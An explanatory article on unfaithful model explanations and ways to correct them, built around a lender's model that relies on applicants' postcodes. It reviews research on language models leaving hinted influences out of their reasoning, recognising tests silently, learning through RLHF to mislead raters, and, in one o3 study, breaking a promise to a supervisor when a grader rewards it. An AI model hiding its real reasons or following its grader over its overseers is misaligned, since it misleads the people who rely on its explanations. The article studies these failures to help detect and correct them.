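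Some researchers use hints that suggest the right answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) took questions the model had got wrong and added a user's uncertain suggestion of the correct answer. It kept the cases where the model changed to the right answer and the reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. It excluded only three cases for explicitly deferring to the suggestion in the reasoning. An operator who checked the kept answers would find them correct, even though the reasoning left out the suggestion that helped the model reach them.

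Training can make this worse. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from problems that came with hints, and copying the hints gave the right answer about 75% of the time. During ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for its performance on the task, it came to follow wrong hints much more often, but its reasoning still rarely mentioned them. Other training methods in the paper made the reasoning more faithful.

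The hint test can show that an explanation left out a particular influence, but passing it doesn't mean that the model's explanations will include other influences. A lender's model might produce explanations that always include a manager's note but leave out the postcode, even when the postcode affects the decision, so the lender needs to test both.

### Translating a model's internal activity

Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team at Anthropic and others worry that models will do more of their processing without showing it in their written reasoning. His examples are Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor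 than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

One alternative is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Lindsey thinks improving, evaluating and deploying this kind of monitoring is increasingly urgent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into text. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close.

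The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the internal activity indicated that the model had identified the situation as a test, although its output didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activations, but the two language models learn together, so the second could in principle recover the right numbers from wording that would mislead a human reader.

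Such a description is therefore another explanation to test. If it mentions the applicant's postcode, the tester should still change the postcode and check whether the recommendation changes.

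## Using corrected explanations to retrain classifiers

Once tests confirm that the lender's model relies on the postcode, the lender has to change the model. It could delete the postcode field and retrain, which is a sensible first step when the data is a table of applications. Deleting the input doesn't work for a hospital tag that appears in a different place on each X-ray, or for an input that is a bad reason in some cases and a good one in others. For these cases, researchers have found ways to train the model on operators' corrections.

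In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects a model's explanations as well as its answers, and the corrections change the model. Teso and Kersting named the approach in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*.

### The training loop

Each round has five steps:

1. Software selects a case, often one where the model is unsure.
2. The operator sees the model's recommendation and an explanation of it.
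3. The operator corrects whatever is wrong.
4. Software turns the correction into extra training examples or a penalty, and retrains the model.
5. The developer tests the new model and decides whether to run another round.

If the recommendation and the explanation are both right, the operator does nothing. If the recommendation is wrong, the operator supplies the right one and can ignore the explanation. If the recommendation is right but the explanation is wrong, the operator corrects the explanation. This last step is new. Ordinary active learning, in which software asks people to label the cases it can learn most from, would count such a case as a success because the label is correct.

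*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) suggests hiding a model's explanations for the first few rounds. The model has learned so little at that stage that its explanations can be arbitrarily bad, and they might draw the operator's attention to irrelevant details.

### Teaching with altered copies

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, uses LIME to score each input. The operator then marks every input that the explanation credits but that shouldn't matter. If *w*ⱼ is the explanation's score for input *j*, the set of marked inputs is

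*C* = {*j* : |*w*ⱼ| > 0 and the operator considers input *j* irrelevant}

For each marked input, CAIPI makes *c* copies of the case. Each copy has a new value for that input but keeps the label and all other inputs. CAIPI adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model. With *c* = 5, two marked inputs produce ten copies.

Suppose the model correctly declines an applicant with unmanageable debts, and the explanation lists both the debts and the postcode. The officer marks the postcode as irrelevant. CAIPI then creates five applications with the same debts and random postcodes, all labelled "decline". A model that relies on the postcode will get some of these wrong, so retraining favours the debts, which predict the correct label in all five.

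The new value can also come from another training case with the same label, but this is risky when the shortcut is strong. If most declined applicants live in one district, a postcode taken from another declined applicant will often be from the same district, and the copy will then add no new information.

Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on small pictures of clothing with a square added in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a neural network classified 97.8% of the training pictures correctly but only 48.2% of the test pictures. Adding one altered copy per picture raised test accuracy to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. Training accuracy fell to 92.4%, as expected when a model stops using a clue that always works in training.

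The researchers simulated these corrections with an operator who found every square, and they added copies for each of the tens of thousands of training pictures. A lender's officers might correct only a few hundred cases.

### Penalising the wrong reason

An earlier method leaves the training cases as they are and changes what the model gets penalised for. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a model to minimise the sum of three terms:

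*L* = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × size of weights

- **Right answers** is −Σ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ, summed over all cases *n* and classes *k*. Here *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct class for case *n* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. The term is small when the model gives the correct answers a high probability.
- **Right reasons** is Σ (*A*ₙⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)², summed over all cases *n* and inputs *j*. *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if the operator marked input *j* as irrelevant in case *n*, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities change when the input *x*ₙⱼ changes slightly. Unmarked inputs add nothing.
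- **Size of weights** is Σ θᵢ², the sum of the model's squared weights. Many training methods include this term to discourage large weights.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. Held-back data usually contain the same shortcut, so developers can't rely on accuracy on those data to choose λ₁, as they normally would. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

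A model with two inputs illustrates the second term. The model computes *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In one case, both inputs are 1, the correct class is the one with probability *p*, and the operator has marked the second input as irrelevant. With two classes, the derivative with respect to *x*₂ is that of log *p* + log(1 − *p*), which equals *w*₂(1 − 2*p*). The table gives each term before scaling by λ₁ or λ₂.

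| Weights | Prediction | Right answers | Right reasons | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 8.4 | 10 |
| (3, 1) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.93 | 10 |
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 16 |

The first two models make the same prediction and have weights of the same overall size, so ordinary training would not favor either. The penalty is nine times larger for the model that relies mainly on the marked input. The third model ignores that input, so its penalty is zero.

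The formula also gives no penalty when *p* is 0.5, however much weight the marked input has, because the factor 1 − 2*p* is then zero. A lender that sends officers only its low-confidence cases would be collecting marks where the penalty has the least effect.

Ross and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits with the same kind of misleading square. Test accuracy was 55% without the penalty and 96% with it, the same as the network reached on ordinary digits. On the clothing pictures, Teso and Kersting found that the penalty and CAIPI did about equally well, at 85.3% and 85.8%. CAIPI works with any kind of model, while the penalty requires one whose output has a usable derivative.

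The number of examples that reviewers need to mark may be manageable. In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, two different rules both gave the right answer, and the network always learned the same one. Marking the inputs for that rule made the network switch to the other. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 when every small batch of training images included some marked ones. These were tiny artificial images with only two rules to learn, so a loan model would probably need more marked examples.

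### When a better model scores worse

The first substantial application was in plant science. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. They used colour photographs and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. Each image showed a small disc of leaf on a nutrient gel. The network for hyperspectral images was 99% accurate, which seemed suspiciously high for a difficult task. Its explanations showed that it identified infected leaves from the gel, which reflected light differently under infected samples.

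A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers encoded this judgment as a mask for each image and retrained the networks with a version of the penalty from Ross and colleagues. They also tested the hyperspectral network on images with the gel replaced by a uniform average, so that the network could no longer use the gel to predict the answer.

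| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original gel | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, gel replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, gel replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Colour photographs, original gel | 89% | 87% |

The original test images contained the same shortcut as the training images, so a network that stopped using it was bound to lose some accuracy on them. A developer who saw only the first row would mistake this loss for damage caused by the correction. The next two rows are better evidence that the correction worked. The size of the gain is less certain, because uniform backgrounds are unrealistic and the original network did far worse with one replacement than with the other.

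The correction only partly worked on the colour photographs, as none of the settings the researchers tried made that network ignore the gel completely. They attribute this to colour photographs not recording the wavelengths that the hyperspectral network mainly used to recognise the disease. For an operator's correction to work fully, the data must contain a relevant feature that the model can use instead.

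In this experiment, researchers applied a single expert rule to every image, so the results don't show what happens when operators mark cases one at a time.

A more recent study had much less success. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, used 1,830 photographs, each showing one person and labelled male or female. They simulated an operator who marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. The original network was 74.58% accurate. The best of 22 retraining runs, which used CAIPI with one copy per case, reached 75.42%, or about two more correct classifications on the stated test set of 257 photographs. Twenty of the 22 runs did worse than the original, the lowest scoring 62.88%.

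Most runs shifted the highlighting towards the person. In the original network, 74% of it fell on the background. CAIPI with five copies of confident cases cut this to 58%, but accuracy fell to 66.10%. As with the leaves, some of the loss might come from the network no longer using a shortcut. Without a test set in which the backgrounds are uninformative, we can't tell how much of the loss is due to this and how much is damage.

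Satriani and colleagues also report that retraining made the errors fairer. Women accounted for 53.8% of the original network's misclassifications and 52.0% after that same CAIPI run. But the network misclassified both groups more often after retraining. Those percentages imply an increase from about 137 to 176 misclassified women per 1,000 photographs, and from about 117 to 163 misclassified men. The split became more even because the increase was slightly larger for men.

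The choice of cases also affected accuracy. With the penalty alone, accuracy was 2.5 to 2.7 points higher with confident cases than with uncertain ones, while with CAIPI it was higher with uncertain cases. A penalty that is weak on borderline cases could explain this, but the study didn't test that explanation.

### Judging altered cases

Operators can also help correct a model without marking any inputs. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CFKD. Software alters an image until the model's answer changes, and a teacher decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

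At the lender, the software might turn a decline into an approval by changing only the postcode. The officer would reply that the applicant still can't afford the loan, and the altered application would become a new training case labelled "decline". If the software had removed the debts instead, the officer would agree with the approval and there would be nothing to correct. This method suits loan officers because they judge an application instead of an explanation, and nobody has to suspect beforehand that the classifier relies on the postcode.

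Bender and colleagues measured accuracy in four groups, formed by the two classes with and without the shortcut, and averaged the results. A model that relies entirely on a shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50%. Across five datasets, the original models scored between 51.1% and 72.7%, and the corrected ones between 78.7% and 94.5%.

Delzer and Bender later compared CFKD with four other correction methods on nine datasets. The closest competitor was RR-ClArC, which builds on the penalty from Ross and colleagues. It penalises the network for responding to a pattern in its internal activity that represents the shortcut. In the table, "both classes" means the shortcut was a strong clue to either answer, and "one class" means it pointed to only one.

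| Task | Shortcut | Before | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness, both classes | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| | Background brightness, one class | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling or not | Watermark, both classes | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| | Watermark, one class | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender, both classes | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
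| | Gender, one class | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast, both classes | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| | Hospital's colour cast, one class | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Stage of ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD scored highest on six of the nine datasets. On one version of the cancer task, however, average accuracy did not change, and accuracy in the worst of the four groups fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

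The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because Delzer and Bender worked on both and the CFKD scores for the five datasets in the first paper reappear unchanged in the second. However, the follicle score before correction is 65.9% in the first paper and 72.5% in the second, so the size of the improvement depends on the paper used.

A bigger problem for a lender is that the teacher was nearly always another model, trained on data without the shortcut. A lender that had such a model could use it instead. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the squares. The person's answers improved the classifier, but less than a model teacher's did. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the gains came from the teacher's judgement and not just from the extra images.

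The software that alters the images also has to be good. On the cancer images, three alternative generators left accuracy at or below the original 55.3%.

RR-ClArC requires labels showing which images contain the shortcut. On the follicle images, it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% when the researchers supplied perfect labels. When they used labels from the clustering tool SpRAy, accuracy fell to 68.8%. Correcting a model with imprecise labels can therefore make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

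### How accurately people correct explanations

Most of these experiments simulated an operator, usually one who never made mistakes. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, measured how well real people correct explanations. Across two experiments, 713 participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The classifier did not exist, so the experiments measured the quality of the corrections but not their effect on a model.

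Participants were scored on the share of the true face area that their final box covered. In the first experiment, scores averaged 0.69 when the original box was wrong and 0.80 when it was right. In the second, they averaged 0.69 and 0.84. The difficulty of the photograph mattered more than whether the original box was right. In the first experiment, participants scored 0.88 on easy photographs and 0.62 on hard ones.

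The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the order of the model's mistakes affected the corrections, so they varied whether most of the wrong boxes came early, late or evenly throughout. The effects were small and inconsistent. For wrong boxes in the first experiment, the average was 0.70 when the model got worse over time and 0.67 when its accuracy stayed constant.

A score of 0.69 for wrong boxes is a large improvement, because half of those boxes originally covered a quarter of the face and the other half missed it completely. But every correct box started at 1, so a score of 0.80 means that people often moved boxes that were already right. This is the equivalent of a wrongful override for explanations. If *a* is the share of boxes that are right to begin with, and the first experiment's scores stay the same, the corrections neither help nor harm on average when

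*a* + 0.125(1 − *a*) = 0.80*a* + 0.69(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* ≈ 0.74. In the experiment, 60% of the boxes were right, and the corrections raised the average overlap from 0.65 to about 0.76. With a model whose boxes were right 90% of the time, training on everyone's corrections would make the explanations worse on average. People might move fewer boxes if they knew the model was that good, and a longer time limit would probably help as well. Still, a developer should check a sample of the corrections before training on them.

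A lender should probably expect lower scores than these, because judging a reason for declining a loan takes expertise, whereas almost anyone can find a face.

### What a correction can leave unchanged

Marking an input as irrelevant doesn't teach the model what is relevant. Ross and colleagues describe a model for pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma had done well in the training data because they had received better care. If a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would stop lowering its risk estimate for these patients but would not learn to raise it. Teso and Kersting note that a correction could also specify the direction of an input's effect or its importance relative to other inputs, but in their experiments they asked only about relevance.

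Operators could instead mark the areas the model should use. In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared the two kinds of mark on the clothing pictures, again with simulated operators. They measured how well the highlighting matched the item of clothing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match rose from 0.27 to 0.65 with "ignore this" marks and to 0.44 with "look here" marks. Accuracy fell slightly with both, from 87.65% to 85.53% and 85.20% respectively. The original network was far more accurate than the 48.2% in Teso and Kersting's experiment, so the squares don't seem to have reduced its accuracy much. The study is therefore better evidence about whether marks can move the highlighting than about whether they can stop a network from using a shortcut.

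A model that can't use one shortcut may also find another. Suppose the two-input model has a third input that always equals the second, as a telephone area code might track a postcode. With weights of (1, 0, 3), it still predicts 0.982 when all inputs are 1. The penalty on the second input is zero, but the model uses the same information as before. CAIPI has the same problem, because its copies change the postcode and keep the area code. In the gender study, the outlines included people's clothes, so a network that stopped relying on the background could still rely on clothing stereotypes.

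The most serious problem arises when the explanation is unfaithful. If the officer marks "short employment history" as irrelevant when the model relied on the postcode, CAIPI makes copies with different employment histories and the same postcode, all labelled "decline". These copies add more declined applications from that district to the training data, which could strengthen the model's reliance on the postcode without the officer knowing about it.

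The penalty avoids part of this problem because it uses the model's own derivative, which Ross and colleagues describe as necessarily faithful. But a derivative describes only the effect of a slight change in an input. Suppose the model subtracts 0.20 from the score of anyone in an area where more than 8% of past borrowers defaulted. For an applicant from an area with a 12% default rate, a slight change in the rate doesn't change the score, so the derivative and the penalty are both zero. The rule could still have decided the application, and retraining would not remove it.

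Schramowski and colleagues state that explanatory interactive learning assumes both that the explanations are faithful and that the operators' feedback is accurate. None of the retraining experiments described here deliberately gave operators unfaithful explanations, so they don't show how much damage such explanations would do.

After retraining, the lender should repeat its tests on the postcode and any inputs that could stand in for it, because the model may still use the postcode even if the explanation no longer shows it. The lender should also check accuracy for people the shortcut gets wrong, such as borrowers from the high-risk district who repaid their loans. That check will miss people the old model wrongly declined, because they never got a loan to repay.

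## Correcting the written explanations of language models

Suppose the lender replaces its classifier with a language model that reads the application, recommends a decision and writes the reason. A written reason has no score for each input, so an officer can't mark the postcode and have software penalise it, as they could with the classifier. If the model declines an applicant for "short employment history", the officer might object because the employer's letter shows nine years in the job. The effect of that objection depends on where it is sent.

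### Four routes for a correction

| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | Which later cases it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer replies in the conversation | The text the model works from | Until the conversation ends, unless software saves it | None beyond this application |
| A developer fine-tunes the model on the officer's edited rationale | The model's weights | Until later training overrides it | Potentially all, and similar ones most |
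| The officer's rating helps train a reward model | The reward model's weights, then the language model's | Until later training overrides it | Potentially all, including kinds no officer has rated |
| A developer adds a rule to an automatic checker | The checker's instructions, but not the language model | Until someone changes the rule | Every explanation the checker reads |

Replying in the conversation works well when an explanation contains a false figure, because the model can reconsider the application using the correct one, nine years. If the model still declines the application but gives a new reason, the officer may have changed only the wording of the explanation. The reply does not change the model used for the next applicant.

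Fine-tuning requires good corrections. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a workflow in which people criticise a model's video captions and the model uses the criticism to rewrite them. The criticism has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. By that standard, an officer would need to write "the employer's letter gives nine years, so remove this reason and reassess" rather than just "wrong reason". But fine-tuning on edited explanations mainly teaches the model to write similar explanations. If officers keep replacing "postcode" with "existing debt", the model will learn to cite debt, whether or not it starts to base its decisions on debt.

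Ratings are quicker to collect than edits, and they have a more serious version of the same problem.

### How ratings reward convincing explanations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns ratings into training in four steps:

1. The language model writes two responses to the same application.
2. An officer picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving each response a score.
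4. The language model writes new responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, set out the usual formulas. If responses A and B have scores *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ, the reward model's probability that an officer prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))

Step 4 then maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the model's odds of writing A rather than B are the original odds multiplied by e^((*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)/β).

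Suppose the model has declined an applicant because of their postcode. Response A gives "short employment history" as the reason, response B gives "postcode", and before training the model is equally likely to write either. Officers prefer A 80% of the time, so the difference in scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 16, so the model then writes "short employment history" 94% of the time.

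This calculation does not depend on what the model relied on, because officers score only the text they can see. Two models that write the same text get the same score. If raters reward explanations that convince them, training produces convincing explanations, which are faithful only when the faithful explanation is also the most convincing.

Conscientious officers can make this worse. An officer who gives an explanation a low score for citing postcode, because it is a bad reason, wants the model to stop using it. But the model can also get a higher score by no longer mentioning postcode while still using it. If postcode helps the model reach decisions that officers approve, the model keeps that benefit when it only drops the mention.

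Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this conflict with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model was told not to rely on stereotypes and had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence about someone's profession. The researchers measured how much the profession affected the choice by replacing it with a neutral word such as "person". When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the effect of the profession on stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

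In the other task, the prompt contained the solution to a maths problem and an instruction not to use it. Picking the best of 16 raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The advantage of having the solution shrank slightly, so some of the gain in accuracy came from choosing better answers generally.

Actual training gave less consistent results. On the pronoun task, unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% of responses with one reward model but stayed at about 13% with another. So the incentive exists, but its effect depends on which responses the reward model scores highly.

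As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues also reran each question without the forbidden information. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the information, and then the reward model scored the response. This cut the 20.8% rate to 10.7%. It helped much less on the maths task, where the better of two versions reduced unfaithful explanations from 27.2% to 23.6%. A lender could similarly rescore an application with a different postcode and show the officer the result beside the explanation, but only if someone already suspected that the postcode affected the decision.

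### Do people fall for it?

The best-known early experiment with human raters is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests, which resembled how people had checked code in a pilot.

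Human reviewers then judged the outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after training. The 35 people who checked answers had three minutes for each and could consult the story. The ten programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they approved, counting only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

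| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were barely more correct, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them overall. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so the higher approval was not due to less effort.

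In one case, the trained model invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the rater wrote but only about a quarter of the benchmark's own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people much less often.

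Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how the models were trained in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for the question-answering task weren't given the story the questions were about, so they couldn't distinguish true answers from false ones. The model being trained was given only the first few hundred words, which left out the information it needed in about 86–88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the best it could do was learn to sound correct. Wen, the original paper's first author, told them that judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

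The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no improvement. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that roughly a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

The human results still hold for those particular models, since people did approve more of their wrong answers, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such models. The fault is instructive for the lender because a reward model that never sees the story is like an officer who rates explanations without opening the applicant's file. An officer who reads the file can rate a true explanation above a persuasive one.

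That remedy works for false content but not for unfaithful explanations, which can't be detected from the file. Wen's raters judged only whether the answers and programs were correct, not whether the arguments gave the model's actual reasons. The experiment therefore shows how training can make false content harder to catch, but it doesn't measure how often training makes explanations unfaithful.

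### Models that follow their grader

A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and supply it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The researchers had to make the developers' and grader's wishes conflict, because a model that follows one behaves identically to a model that follows the other as long as the two agree.

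Researchers trained two copies of the same model version on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

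| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents, so most of the 78 points come from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. This is less encouraging than it may sound, because that copy kept its promise when it expected a reward for doing so, and its leadership's wishes, which pointed the other way, mattered much less. The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, although it was weaker on some tests.

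No one rated an explanation in this study, and the grader in the documents was software that scores code, so the study's relevance to explanations is an inference. A model with this tendency would be expected to give whatever reasons it predicts the grader will reward, and high ratings from officers couldn't show whether those were its real reasons. The experiment isn't evidence that training had taught the model to hide its reasons, because in one published example its reasoning openly described its plan as deception. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues caution that other runs could differ.

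Graders sometimes see reasoning that developers didn't intend them to score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders could see the written reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. The same thing happened at Anthropic in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily reward it for sounding good, so these accidents may have done little harm. But they show that developers can accidentally make it possible for ratings to influence a model's written reasoning.

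### Helping the rater

One way to help raters who can't see enough is to show them more. Much of the improvement that Chandna and colleagues found depended on giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. When they kept the newer language model but withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They didn't test the two changes separately, so the reward model's share of the improvement is unknown. Citations to the case file also give a human rater more evidence to check, but some of the trained model's arguments in Wen's experiment quoted real passages selectively to support a wrong answer, and a checker that confirms only that a quotation exists would have passed them.

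Another response is to have an AI critic point out possible errors before the person decides. McAleese and colleagues proposed this for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, which is a good argument for using several critics.

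The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This suggests that critics will also struggle to detect unfaithful explanations, which often mislead by leaving out the input that mattered. These omissions are harder to notice than a missing sample size in a psychology paper, because an explanation that cites "short employment history" looks complete even if the decision depended on the applicant's postcode. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, so a critic could catch all 100 errors without penalty by flagging everything.

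Critics are sometimes wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. The three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower, so roughly one in six of their criticisms was mistaken. But they raised more significant issues than the top-rated human, and a busy officer might accept the extra errors for that reason.

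The person then has to catch the critic's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They didn't always act on the errors they recognised, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Since other forms of AI assistance have lowered the share of errors people catch, a lender should measure how well its officers catch errors with and without the critic before relying on it.

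The design of the review tool may also affect how many problematic explanations people find. *ExCritique* (2026) displays many AI-generated explanations alongside automatic quality scores, and people using it found more problematic ones than people using a simpler tool, even in a short timed task.

### Rewarding explanations that predict

Even with this help, a person or a model must still judge the text. A different approach rewards an explanation only if it helps someone predict what the model will do in another case. If a lender's model declines an applicant and the explanation is "short employment history", a reader would predict that the model would also decline the same person at a different address. If the model approves that application, the explanation gets no reward.

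*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a method for training a language model to explain its answers more accurately, with a second language model in place of the human reader. Hase and Potts added a cue to each question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and ran the first model with and without it. The second model read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training then made reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and misleading reasoning less likely.

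The method's score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the reader identified and the share of uninfluenced answers that it cleared, so a reader that always answers "no influence" scores zero. Training raised this score by about 35 points on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When ordinary related questions replaced the planted cues, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer.

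This is the only approach here that directly rewards faithfulness, but it doesn't improve the model's reasons. Hase and Potts note that a trained model may still defer to the professor, as long as its reasoning says so. That is a useful first stage for a lender, because an explanation that openly cites the postcode shows the officer a bad reason, which the officer can then object to. If the lender then used the objection to rate the explanation, that would restore the incentive to leave the postcode out.

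Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When their software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model. The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models could also do this for new kinds of prompt, including prompts with planted cues.

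Training models to write out the cause, which is what a lender needs, gave mixed results. An explanation is most valuable when it names a cause the officer hadn't thought of, since anyone who already has a particular edit in mind can run it and see the effect. Three tools for reading the models' internal activity, including the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6, didn't help another AI predict the effects of edits any better than it could from the conversation alone.

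Developers can apply similar tests to the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to describe why a reward model prefers one response to another, using feedback from experiments that alter the responses. A lender might use this method to discover that its reward model favours any explanation that mentions employment.

### A pipeline that checks every explanation

Netflix has built the fourth route on a large scale. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a system that writes short reasons for recommending a film or series, such as "a funny, heartfelt holiday romance" much like one the member has watched. During the trial it handled hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to read. Each one went through the same loop:

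1. A language model drafts the explanation.
2. A second language model, the judge, passes or fails it on each required criterion and gives a reason.
3. If it fails, the first model gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times.
4. If it still fails, the system drops it and shows nothing.

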